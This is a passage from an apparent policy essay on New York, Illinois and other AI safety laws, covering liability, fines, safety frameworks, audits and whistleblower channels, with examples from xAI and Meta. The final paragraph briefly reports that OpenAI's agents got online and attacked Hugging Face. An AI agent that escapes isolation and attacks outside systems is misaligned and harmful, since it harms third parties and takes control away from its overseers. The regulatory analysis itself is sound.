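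The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill that a senator introduced in February, offers more generous protection. It would free a developer from liability for critical harms if the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. This would remove a reason to hide mistakes, but also much of the penalty for not looking for them, because a developer could publish a thin protocol with little effort and then be careless without being reckless. Reducing the penalty when a developer reports a particular incident gives the public more in return.

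#### Publishing before release

The state laws would have applied to Grok 4's missing system card. New York requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments by the time it releases a new model, and a system card that contains them is enough. xAI would have had to publish its card by the launch or break the law.

Whether it would have obeyed is less certain. Writing the card would have cost little, but postponing a major launch by six weeks could easily have cost more than $1 million, New York's maximum fine for a first violation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the legislature cut the maximum fines by 90%, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, to bring them closer to California's. Still, a developer that knows the deadline can prepare the card while it trains the model, so the launch need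 not be delayed. For a company that has merely neglected the paperwork, a small fine and a fixed date may be enough.

These penalties would do little to deter the hypothetical refusing firm. Even if punishment were certain, an *F* of $3 million would be $197 million less than the safeguard costs the firm. A state would have to prove about 67 violations for the fines to match that cost. The EU's percentage-based fine is a stronger deterrent. For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, 3% is $300 million, the same penalty as in the example, but it would change the firm's decision only if the chance of paying it were at least about two in three.

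The laws also let developers decide much of what goes into their safety frameworks. A developer can face a penalty for breaking its framework, so it has an incentive to promise less. New York tries to limit this by making large developers publish their reasons within 30 days of any material change to the framework. Such a rule would have required xAI to explain why its final framework dropped the limits in its draft, but only if the draft had counted as a framework.

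Disclosure rules can slightly reward ignorance. New York prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. A company that has run few tests can say in good faith that it knows of no serious danger. A court could still find that statement unreasonable, and the company's required summary of its assessments would show how few it had carried out.

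#### Auditors and employees

Illinois has gone further than the other states by requiring annual audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this a significant new obligation with no equivalent in California or New York. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a large developer that fails to get an audit faces the same penalties as one that fails to report an incident.

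The senate version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted material. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. A thorough annual inspection is close to what Heyes recommended, and it could uncover problems that a company had avoided looking for.

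The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including the developer's own framework. If that framework doesn't mention isolating test machines, the auditor might never ask whether one is connected to the internet. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a more lenient one the following year. It may restrict note-taking and make the auditor read documents on its premises, which protects trade secrets but slows the work.

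Employees may be a better source than auditors, because in several of these cases someone on staff already knew. New York's final law does not protect whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The Illinois senate's version forbids developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, update the employee monthly on the complaint, and share complaints with officers and directors at least quarterly.

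A channel like this addresses both kinds of failure. It carries a warning to people who might otherwise never hear it, as happened at OpenAI in May 2026 and perhaps between X's safety teams and xAI. If the directors then do nothing, they can't easily claim later that they didn't know. But a quarterly report could have reached OpenAI's board too late, because the company's agents attacked Hugging Face about six weeks after staff had first seen agents get online. The channel also would not have covered the warnings of Meta's child-safety staff about romantic chatbots, because those warnings concerned neither a catastrophe nor a breach of this law.
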